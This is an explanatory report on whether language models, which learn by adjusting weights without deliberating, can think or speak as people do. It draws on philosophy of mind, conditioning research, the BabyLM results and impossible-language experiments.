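# Can a machine that learned without thinking think or speak as people do?

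## What is being asked when we ask whether a learning machine thinks or speaks?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Companies usually train it further to hold conversations and solve problems, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The model becomes fluent because a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside it in response to examples, without anyone writing in the rules of grammar. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the resulting machine thinks, whether it says anything when it produces a sentence, and whether it does either in the way people do.

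This dispute began long before machines could learn. René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even a dull person can. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether a judge, conversing by text, can tell a machine from a person. John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers in Chinese by following rules but understands none of it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces part of today's disagreement to authors who talk past one another because they use "reasoning" and "understanding" in different ways. The same could happen with "thinking" and "speaking."

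### Learning and thinking

Learning here means lasting improvement at a task through experience, whatever the mechanism. The philosopher Jacob Browning uses a similar definition in an essay on "mindless learning". A student who works through a proof learns, and so does a dog trained with treats to sit at the snap of a finger. Whether the learner was thinking is a separate question.

In its broad sense, thinking is any movement from one mental content to another. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) uses this sense, so it counts as thinking when the idea of Paris brings up the idea of France. This kind of link is an association, in which one idea brings up another without being a reason for it.

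Inference demands more. Someone who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet treats the first belief as a reason for the second. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. Paul Boghossian requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that the thoughts follow a rule that is built into the mind's architecture and applies to their form, regardless of their content. One such rule leads from "this is F" and "if this is F, it is G" to "this is G". Cameron Buckner requires even less. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, but one population has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot easily kick. Buckner thinks a lioness makes an inference when she groups the scene before her with earlier ones like it and attacks. He sees no sharp line between inference and association. If he is right,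 we should expect some answers about machines to be matters of degree.

Thinking can also mean conscious deliberation, as when a person weighs a job offer. Most people probably picture this when asked whether machines think.

Whether a machine counts as thinking can depend on how much we require of thinking. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT is not a thinker because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker can be irrational, because bad inferences are still inferences. They add that a mind might work by association alone, without making any inferences. They hold that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

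Consciousness is a separate question. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow the same for inference. Only deliberation, as defined here, includes consciousness, so proof that no language model is conscious would rule out deliberation but not association or inference. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but they treat whether those models reason as unsettled.

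### Speaking, and doing things as people do them

A system that produces well-formed sentences speaks in a minimal sense. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a well-formed English sentence, but it is nonsense.

Meaning something by a sentence takes more than producing the words. If water happened to wear the words "bridge closed" into a rock, the marks would look like a warning, but nobody would have meant anything by them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that chatbots' text lacks even literal meaning, because it would need certain intentions behind it and language models cannot plausibly have the right ones.

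A speech act is something a speaker does by saying something, such as asserting, asking or promising. Performing one takes more than saying meaningful words. An actor who says "I promise to pay you" on stage uses the words with their ordinary meaning but takes on no debt by saying them.

"As people do" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the machine behaves outwardly as a person does, that the same kind of inner process produces the behaviour, or that the machine acquired the ability the way people do. A thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981 shows why a match in behaviour leaves the question of process open. Millière and Buckner describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose makers have stored in advance a good reply to anything a judge might ask. Its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's,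 but it only looks up answers, and most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Millière and Buckner do not think language models are Blockheads, because the models also blend patterns from their training text into new output.

Machines and people can come to behave alike even if they learn differently. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that young adult speakers of American English know between 30,000 and 100,000 words, which means that children learn about 7 to 10 a day, mostly as a by-product of reading. The language model Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 100,000 years to read that much.

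### How a language model is made and run

Take the words "so long and thanks for", the running example of Jurafsky and Martin. Software splits the text into tokens, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer after layer, it revises each list in the light of the tokens that came before. What happens at each layer depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities: raise the number e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. In a toy version with a vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin give these figures:

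| Possible next word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

Suppose that the next word in the training text is in fact "all". The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word:

loss = −ln(0.44) ≈ 0.82

If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln(0.08), or about 2.53. A model that gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

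For this measure of loss, calculus shows that each score should move in proportion to the gap between the ideal probability (1 for the correct word, 0 for the rest) and the probability the model gave. The score for "all" should go up in proportion to 0.56, and the scores for "the", "your" and "that" should go down in proportion to 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Moving the scores by those amounts would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.64. The training program cannot set the scores directly, so it works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

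The same thing happens at every position in the text, with "long" as the correct answer after "so", and "and" as the correct answer after "so long". The program averages the losses over a batch of text, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. This stage is called pretraining. The program is trained only to predict the next token, but doing that well can require learning much else. For example, knowing some arithmetic helps it predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2".

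To generate text, the model repeats the prediction step. A program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, say "all", and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the token after "so long and thanks for all", and "the" now gets 0.77. The weights stay fixed throughout. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", which can cause confusion in a debate about whether models infer, because this use of the word has nothing to do with reasons.

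A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages:

- Instruction tuning repeats the prediction exercise on a special collection of instructions and suitable responses.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better. Asked how to embezzle money, the model should come to favour a refusal over a tip about fake expense reports.
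- Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems with a checkable answer. Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8; how many slices does he eat if he finishes them all? Training makes the outputs that reach 48 more likely and those that miss it less likely.

Improvements in capability come increasingly from work done after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. Claims about what "predicting the next word" can or cannot produce therefore cover, at best, part of how current models learn.

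Something like learning, called in-context learning, also happens while a model is in use. In an example from Gottlieb and colleagues, a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and the model has to find the number that goes with 4. Models answer 9, in line with the rule y = 2x + 1, although no weight has changed. This fits the definition of learning awkwardly, since the improvement lasts only as long as the examples remain in the text the model is processing. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) nonetheless see a growing role for learning during use, particularly in systems that act and receive feedback.

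Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can spread a problem that needs many sequential steps over many passes through the network. As *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out, "reasoning" in AI research can refer simply to the production of this text. In that sense it is trivially true that models reason, but this does not establish whether they make inferences.

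### The argument under examination

These distinctions let us set out a common argument about language models in steps. Browning defends versions of premises 1 and 3, while premise 2 is a further claim.

1. The machine learned without thinking.
2. Nothing in such learning could produce thought.
3. Fluent language can exist without thought.
4. Therefore, the machine's fluency is no evidence that it thinks.

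Premise 3 does not establish the conclusion on its own. A fever can occur without malaria and is still evidence of malaria, because fevers are more common among people who have it. An observation supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To reach the conclusion, one would have to show that fluency of this kind is just as probable without thought as with it, which is a much stronger claim than that fluency can occur without thought.

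The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If nothing in the training could produce thought, and the machine has no other source of it, then the probability that the machine thinks is zero before anyone reads its output, and no output could raise that probability. In that case, premises 1 and 2 already entail that the machine does not think, and premise 3 is hardly needed.

The argument must also use "thinking" in the same sense throughout. Premise 1 is easy to grant if thinking means conscious deliberation, since adjusting weights to reduce an error involves no conscious deliberation that anyone can identify. But granting it in that sense doesn't justify concluding that fluency is no evidence of thinking in the sense of inference or association.

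Premise 1 depends on whether animals, people and machines can learn without thinking, which is the next question in this report. Premise 2 depends on whether something learned without thinking could itself be thinking. Discoveries about how trained models work internally bear on that, as does the status of their written reasoning. Premise 3 depends on whether fluent language requires thought. The conclusion conflicts with Turing's test, which treats conversation as a guide to thinking. Searle's Chinese room argument supports a similar conclusion, but it is based on what it is to run a program rather than on how the program came about.

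The argument does not address speaking. Even if it succeeded, it would leave open whether language models say anything or only produce sentences. The answer depends on whether meaning and speech acts require a thinker to produce the words.

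## Can animals, people and machines learn without thinking?

Browning published his essay on mindless learning in the magazine Noema in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. In it he argued against the assumption that thinking drives learning. On that view, all learning is more or less like learning a theorem about squares by manipulating shapes in your imagination until you see how the parts fit. The view came naturally to Enlightenment philosophers who took reasoning to be what makes us human, and Browning thinks early AI researchers shared it.

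He contrasts it with a tradition that runs from David Hartley, David Hume and James Mill to the twentieth-century behaviourists. These writers explained much of human and animal learning as associations built through repetition and reward. Browning's cat runs to the kitchen when it hears a can opener. Because it also runs at similar sounds, he concludes that it need not be reasoning about can openers. The example is weaker than it looks, since a person who goes to the door at the sound of the wrong car may well have made a mistaken inference. His example of children who learn multiplication tables by reciting them is better, because the children can give an answer without knowing why it is right.

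Evolution is Browning's model for learning without thinking. Chance variations arise, the variants that suit their surroundings leave more descendants, and over many generations this produces complicated organs, such as eyes, that no organism planned. Browning draws a general method from this: many trials, some way of varying the response from one trial to the next, and a signal of whether the result fits the task better or worse. He thinks machine learning uses the same method.

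Browning's account is inexact in places. Evolution improves a lineage without any individual having to get better at anything through its own experience, so it counts as learning only in an extended sense. A program that trains a language model uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight, rather than trying random changes and keeping the ones that help. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word. Browning describes it as learning to guess words hidden inside a text, which is how a different family of models, including Google's BERT, learns. His other example, the Go program AlphaGo, searched through simulated continuations of the game before each move, although Browning lists simulation among the ways learners with minds avoid harmful or wasteful trials. Still, none of this shows that evolution or the adjustment of weights involves a thinker, and his argument requires only that they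 don't.

### Learning from errors of prediction

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. The rule gives the bell a strength, which measures how far the dog expects food on hearing it, and updates that strength after every trial:

change in strength = rate × (outcome − prediction)

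The outcome is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not. The prediction is the total strength of all the signals present, here only the bell. Suppose that the rate is 0.2 and that the bell starts with a strength of zero. Food follows the bell three times and then fails to follow it twice:

| Trial | Outcome | Prediction | Error | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.200 | 0.200 |
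| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | +0.160 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.640 | +0.128 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.488 | −0.488 | −0.098 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.390 | −0.390 | −0.078 | 0.312 |

The gains shrink over the first three trials because the food is less surprising each time. The last two trials are an example of extinction, the weakening of an association by repeatedly presenting one item without the other.

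The Rescorla-Wagner rule adds up the strengths of all the signals present, so it can explain a result that a simple count of pairings cannot. Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s that rats that had learned to fear a noise that came before a shock learned little about a light he later added to the noise, an effect known as blocking. Under the rule, a noise with a strength of 1 already predicts the shock fully. The error is therefore zero, and the light gains no strength however often the shock follows it.

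An artificial neuron of the simplest kind multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule for training one:

change in weight = rate × (target − output) × input

If the input is 1 when the bell rings and 0 when it does not, the neuron's output is the total weight of the signals present. This total is Rescorla and Wagner's prediction, and the two rules become the same equation. Pretraining starts from the same kind of gap, between the ideal probability of each next word and the probability the model gave it.

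The equation doesn't show that a dog learns without thinking, even though none of its terms stands for a reason or a belief and a simple circuit could carry it out. A rule can correctly describe the course of learning without settling what goes on in the learner. A person who consciously revised her estimate after each trial could produce the same numbers. The description is also incomplete, because animals often respond to the bell again after extinction and a rest, although under the rule the lost strength is gone.

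The rule also works only if the dog can already hear the bell and want the food. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, cites W. V. Quine's observation that even the strictest behaviourists relied heavily on innate mechanisms. Buckner adds that a mind with no structure would learn no more from experience than a slab of mineral. So learning without thinking still requires some built-in equipment, and may require a great deal.

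### Do people form associations by reasoning?

In *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning* (2009), Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argue that people learn associations by effortful reasoning rather than mindlessly. On their account, a person who learns that a tone precedes a shock has formed a conscious belief that it does. People who show the conditioned response can usually state the connection. If an experimenter tells them that no more shocks will come, their response to the tone drops at once, with no need for trials in which the tone comes alone.

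Blocking in people also looks like a conclusion from premises. Suppose that one food causes an allergic reaction, and that eating it with a second food causes the same reaction. To conclude that the second food is harmless, a person must assume that two harmful foods would cause a worse reaction than one. People show more blocking after experimenters tell them that effects add up in this way, which is hard to explain if they are only correcting prediction errors.

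A finding that Pierre Perruchet published in 1985 is hard to explain on this account. His participants heard a tone, and a puff of air to the eye followed it on a random half of the trials. After several puffs in a row, they expected another less strongly, as gamblers expect red after a run of black, yet they blinked more readily at the tone. If the belief caused the blink, they should have blinked less readily. So some human conditioning probably happens independently of belief. But in most laboratory conditioning of adults, the belief is present and may well cause the response, so these experiments are poor evidence for learning without thought. Better evidence comes from learners who could hardly have reasoned their way to what they know.

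### Slime moulds, letter strings and infants

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell that can spread over many centimetres and has no nervous system. Browning mentions in passing that slime moulds learn. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour showed this in 2016 by making slime moulds cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. They laced some of the bridges with quinine or caffeine, which are bitter but were harmless at the doses used. At first the slime moulds crossed the bitter bridges slowly, but by the sixth day they crossed about as fast as others did on plain bridges. Tiredness or damage would not explain the change, because slime moulds used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and their hesitation over quinine came back after two days without it. Psychologists call this habituation, the fading of a response to something that recurs without consequence. It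 is real learning, and it is implausible that slime moulds think, but habituation is about the simplest kind of learning and much simpler than learning grammar.

In 1967, Arthur Reber studied how people learn something closer to language, an artificial grammar. This is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string of letters is grammatical if following arrows from the start to the end spells it out. For example, a grammar might let an opening T be followed by any number of Ps and then an X, but never directly by a V. Reber had people memorise grammatical strings without telling them that there were any rules. He then told them about the rules' existence and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They got about 79% right, where guessing would give 50%, but could say little about the rules.

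Reber called this implicit learning, and critics soon asked what his participants had actually learned. Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau reported in 1990 that people who had studied only the permitted pairs of letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Someone who consciously remembers that TP is common and has never seen TV can sort many strings correctly without knowing the grammar, even unconsciously. In a 1994 review, David Shanks and Mark St. John objected that experimenters had asked participants about rules and concluded that they knew nothing, when the participants might have been able to report fragments such as letter pairs. This criticism seriously weakens the claim that people absorb whole grammars unconsciously. It is weaker evidence that they reasoned, since noticing that two letters often go together is not inference.

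Such learning also does not seem to need a good conscious memory of the examples. Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire (1992) gave a similar task to patients with amnesia, who form few lasting conscious memories. The patients were worse than healthy people at recognising the strings they had studied, but they sorted new strings about as well. Both groups were right roughly 65% of the time. The patients may still have had conscious hunches while sorting, so the experiment does not rule out a role for consciousness.

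Infants learn something similar from speech. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech without pauses, made up of four invented words such as "bidaku" and "golabu" in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next syllable, so "da" followed "bi" with a probability of 1. After a word ended, any of the other three could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of about a third. Nothing else marked the word boundaries. Afterwards the infants listened for an average of 7.60 seconds to sequences that straddled a word boundary and 6.77 seconds to the words themselves. They had evidently told the two apart, since infants often attend longer to what is less familiar. It is hard to imagine eight-month-olds doing this by deliberation.

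Linguists had thought of using such probabilities long before. In 1955, Zellig Harris proposed finding the boundaries of meaningful units by calculating, in effect, how predictable each next sound was, as Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recount in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. The methods that split text into tokens for language models are closely related to his.

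### How much language does a learner need?

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children take in between 2 and 7 million words a year, which adds up to fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, on the order of 100,000 times as much. If models need that much text to learn grammar, their success shows little about what a child could learn from the amount children take in.

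The BabyLM Challenge tests this. Its organisers invite researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. For the first round, they compiled film subtitles, children's books, Wikipedia articles and other text. About 5% of the collection was speech addressed to children. One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

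| Model | Training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, overall winner | 100 million words | 85% |
| ELC-BERT, smaller version | 10 million words | 80% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |

The entry that did best on this test alone scored 86%, about three points below people. A model trained on as many words as a child encounters had matched one trained on roughly ten thousand times as many.

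A model could score well on such pairs by picking up shallow cues, so Warstadt and colleagues also tested which generalisations the models favour. In one exercise the model learns to sort sentences such as "The big dog barked" from sentences such as "A dog barked". It could do this using either the adjective or the word "the". Test sentences such as "A big dog barked", which has the adjective but not "the", show which one it uses. On a scale from −1 (always the surface feature) to 1 (always the grammatical one), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Futrell and Mahowald describe another experiment, by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, in which every verb in the training text was right next to its subject. That text fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The trained models followed the subject rule, preferring "The key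 to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are".

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give reasons not to treat these scores as a model of how children learn. Most of the models they reviewed went through their text between three and ten times, so a limit of 100 million words may mean a billion words processed, while a child hears each sentence once. The BabyLM organisers reply that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to repeated training. Many of the best entries are relatives of BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a child must learn to produce sentences from the first word onward. The tests also have models choose the better of two sentences, which is easier than judging one alone, as people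 can.

Conversation and pictures have so far not made models learn more efficiently, although children learn from people who answer them and point at things. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no interactive entry in the challenge beat the entries trained on text alone, and no entry that used other kinds of input beat the organisers' baselines. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes small models that learned from dialogue and then from rewards for good replies. The best of them scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline. These early attempts used crude substitutes for a parent, so they are little evidence of whether company and sight help children. The gap in efficiency between children and models remains largely unexplained.

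### Chomsky's objection and the impossible languages

Chomsky has long argued that what children hear is compatible with many grammars, yet they reliably learn the right one. He infers that they are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints specific to language that rules out most of the others. All known languages, for instance, seem to have rules based on phrases. In English, a verb agrees with its subject however many words come between them, and no known language has a rule that places the verb's ending exactly four words after the verb.

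A learner without such constraints ought to pick up a counting language as easily as English. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs do this, learning possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If they are right, the success of language models does nothing to explain why human languages are the way they are, or how children learn them.

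Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission*. They rewrote the 100-million-word BabyLM collection into several unnatural languages and trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on each. In one language, the marker of a singular verb moves four words to the right, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf" followed by the marker. Other languages reverse all or part of each sentence, or shuffle the words by a fixed rule or at random. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

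GPT-2 reached lower perplexity, and did so sooner, on English or a close control version of it than on any of the altered languages. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn. The differences were small for reversed sentences and counting rules, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the counting languages more closely. GPT-2 learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less well than it learned to predict it directly after the verb.

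Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think these results favour Chomsky. A random shuffle has no order to learn. The hardest of the rule-governed shuffles used a different fixed order for each sentence length, which amounts to learning many languages at once, and any learner would find that harder than learning one. They base their case instead on GPT-2 having learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Their point about the large differences is fair, but it doesn't account for the small ones, which are still evidence against "equal facility".

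The small differences may not be dependable. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. Swapping the first and third words of each sentence made most of the languages slightly easier to learn. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings, either of which could have affected the result. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 ended with a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.63 on a variant with an unnatural rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed English. That gap is wide, but it comes from a single training run for each language,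 and reversal had made little difference in the earlier experiments.

Larger models complicate matters further. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a model's perplexity is on an altered language than on the matching natural one:

| Alteration of English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
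| Verb marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Shuffled by a fixed rule | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Shuffled at random | +84% | +92% | +39% |

With the larger models, Llama and Qwen, the gap nearly closes for the counting rule. This is weaker evidence for Chomsky than it looks, because both models had already learned English from enormous amounts of text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered versions. They were more like a fluent speaker learning a code than a child learning a first language.

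People in that position can learn impossible rules too. In an experiment that Mariacristina Musso and colleagues published in 2003, adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) reply to 25 commentaries on their article, cites the experiment as a reason not to require a model to fail where people may succeed. Ziv and colleagues cite it for the finding that real and impossible rules engaged different regions of the brain. These two points are compatible. The adults may have worked out the artificial rules as a puzzle and learned the natural ones some other way, in which case ease of learning alone would never distinguish a possible language from an impossible one.

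Kallini and Potts (2025) argue in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that it is a mistake to treat the matter as a pass-or-fail test. They would rather alter the models, for example by limiting their near-perfect memory for long stretches of text, and see which changes bring the models' preferences closer to those of human languages. That seems the more promising use of the method, because the results shift so much with model size and training settings.

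A disagreement about inductive bias underlies the experiments. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well, and every learner has some. Chomsky's universal grammar is a hard bias that rules out most grammars for the child. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the success of neural networks weakens the case for it. A large network can represent almost any pattern, and could simply memorise its training text, yet it tends to learn simple patterns that carry over to new sentences. A soft preference can therefore explain learning that linguists had attributed to hard limits. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the preference might still be innate in people, and even specific to language.

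In the same reply, Futrell and Mahowald also reject the argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman," that models can represent only strings of words because they train on strings of words. They point out that children learn from streams of sound but come to know more than sound patterns. Their critics have better arguments. Futrell and Mahowald themselves grant that models still need far more text than children and improve along a different path. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, hold that formal linguistic theory explains the course of children's learning better than language models do. If "as people do" refers to how the ability was acquired, these differences in quantity and path mean that today's large models did not learn language as people do, whichever side is right about universal grammar.

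### Acquiring grammar without working it out

Neither side in this dispute supposes that a child deliberates about verb agreement. Chomsky thinks the child's grammar develops under innate constraints, while Futrell and Mahowald think it could come from softer, more general preferences. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Lupyan (2025) mentions his five-year-old, a highly competent speaker who cannot explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Most adults can explain little more. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", but few could state a rule for this or remember learning one.

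This holds for grammar more than for the rest of language. Adults learning a second language often study rules and apply them deliberately. Even infants may do something like inference when they learn words. In experiments in the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin found that children of about 18 months attach a new word to the toy the speaker is looking at, even if they were looking at a different one. And some theorists describe learning grammar itself as unconscious theory-building, in which the child tests hypotheses against what it hears. Such a process could count as thinking on an undemanding account of inference, such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, even though the child is unaware of it.

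If "thinking" means deliberation, premise 1 of the argument about language models is true of pretraining, but it is also largely true of how people learn grammar. So the premise cannot by itself show that a model's command of grammar differs from a person's.

The premise that machines learn without thinking is less secure for the later stages of training. People sometimes learn by thinking alone, as when they understand something better by explaining it to themselves. Lombrozo argues in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* that some AI systems do too. Reinforcement learning often makes successful reasoning traces more likely, along with the answers they lead to. If writing such a trace is a way of thinking, models trained this way did not learn everything they know without thinking.

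## If a system learned without thinking, could what it learned be thinking?

Premise 2 of the argument about language models, that nothing in unthinking learning could produce thought, is false as a general principle. Evolution does not deliberate, draw inferences or associate ideas, yet it produced people, who do all three. Careful thought can also produce things that do not think, such as the thermostats engineers design. So we cannot tell whether something thinks just from how it came about.

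This does not refute every version of the premise. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and it built animals that move, perceive and keep learning. Pretraining adjusts the numbers in a network that engineers have already designed, mostly using text. Someone could accept that evolution produced thinkers and still deny that pretraining can, but they would need a reason specific to pretraining, such as a limit on what anything could learn by predicting text.

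Philosophers have published several arguments on the question. In what follows, an objection without an author's name does not come from that published debate.

### Associative learning can produce more than associations

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) point out that how something is learned does not determine what type of thing is learned. They imagine a child whose father makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The child might form an association, so that the thought of Daddy being home brings dinner to mind. But the child might instead come to believe, from the same evenings, that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The belief can be true or false, and the child can reason from it. Merely associating "green" with "toucan" is different from thinking that some toucan is green.

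A neural network consists of weighted connections, so in one sense it is trivially associative. But Gottlieb and colleagues note that this doesn't mean all the mental processes in such a network would be associations between ideas. Brains also consist of connected cells, and people use them to make inferences.

### "All it does is predict the next word"

In 2024, Millière and Buckner gave the name "redescription fallacy" to denying that a system has a mental capacity merely because a simpler, non-mental description of the system is also true. A common example is the argument that a language model cannot reason because all it does is predict words. Brain activity can be thought even though it is also neurons firing, just as a piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings.

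An argument that a system lacks a capacity because it fits a certain description needs evidence that no such system could have that capacity. For example, a piano cannot slide smoothly from one note to the next because its hammers strike strings of fixed pitch. A sceptic about language models needs an explanation of this kind.

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the argument. It ignores the later stages of training, which adapt models to other tasks, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make the first point by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant,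 but the company developed it to displace water and seems never to have reworked the basic formula for lubrication, so Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is a lubricant. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because companies train them further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

This comparison establishes what models are for, but the question is whether they can reason. WD-40 lubricates well whatever its function. Similarly, a model might reason even if it was trained only to predict text, or fail to reason even though a company trained it to.

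Grzankowski and colleagues have a better argument, about explanation. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives advice on baking. Both predict the next token, so we cannot use that fact to explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor instructions for whisking an egg. To explain the difference, we have to look at what each model learned.

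Arguments from word prediction continue to appear. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds that models imitate reasoning because they have learned relations, such as the one between slippery floors and falls, as associations between words. But training models to complete text doesn't show that they learned these relations as word associations. The dispute is about whether a model gets from the floor to the fall by association or by applying something like a belief about causes.

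*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, in effect a fixed rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. This description is accurate, but it cannot rule out reasoning on its own, because two systems could produce the same probabilities in very different ways, one by looking up stored answers, like Blockhead, and the other by working them out.

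### What a training history can tell us

A model's history is still evidence about it. Some of its errors make sense only in light of how it was made. Millière and Buckner mention that GPT-3 received "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models had trouble with arithmetic. Mathematicians can also prove limits on what a network of a given design can compute in a single pass.

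In a 2024 paper, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. They asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Anyone who decodes letter by letter should do about equally well on both.

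This is evidence that GPT-4 relied partly on what usually gets written, but it does not rule out reasoning. People, too, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that content affects language models similarly on logical tasks, and that the models tend to be less confident on problems that people take longer to solve.

Training data also affects how much a model's success shows about its ability. Full marks show little about a student who found the answer key online. Likewise, plausible chess moves show less about a model that trained on thousands of recorded games. In both cases, better evidence would come from new problems that differ from the familiar ones in ways that affect how they are solved.

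On some theories, history helps determine what a mental state is about. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. Many philosophers say the state is about flies, because evolution preserved it for catching flies. If it were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be mistaken. If these philosophers are right, a state's origin helps determine its nature, but the process that selected it need not involve thought.

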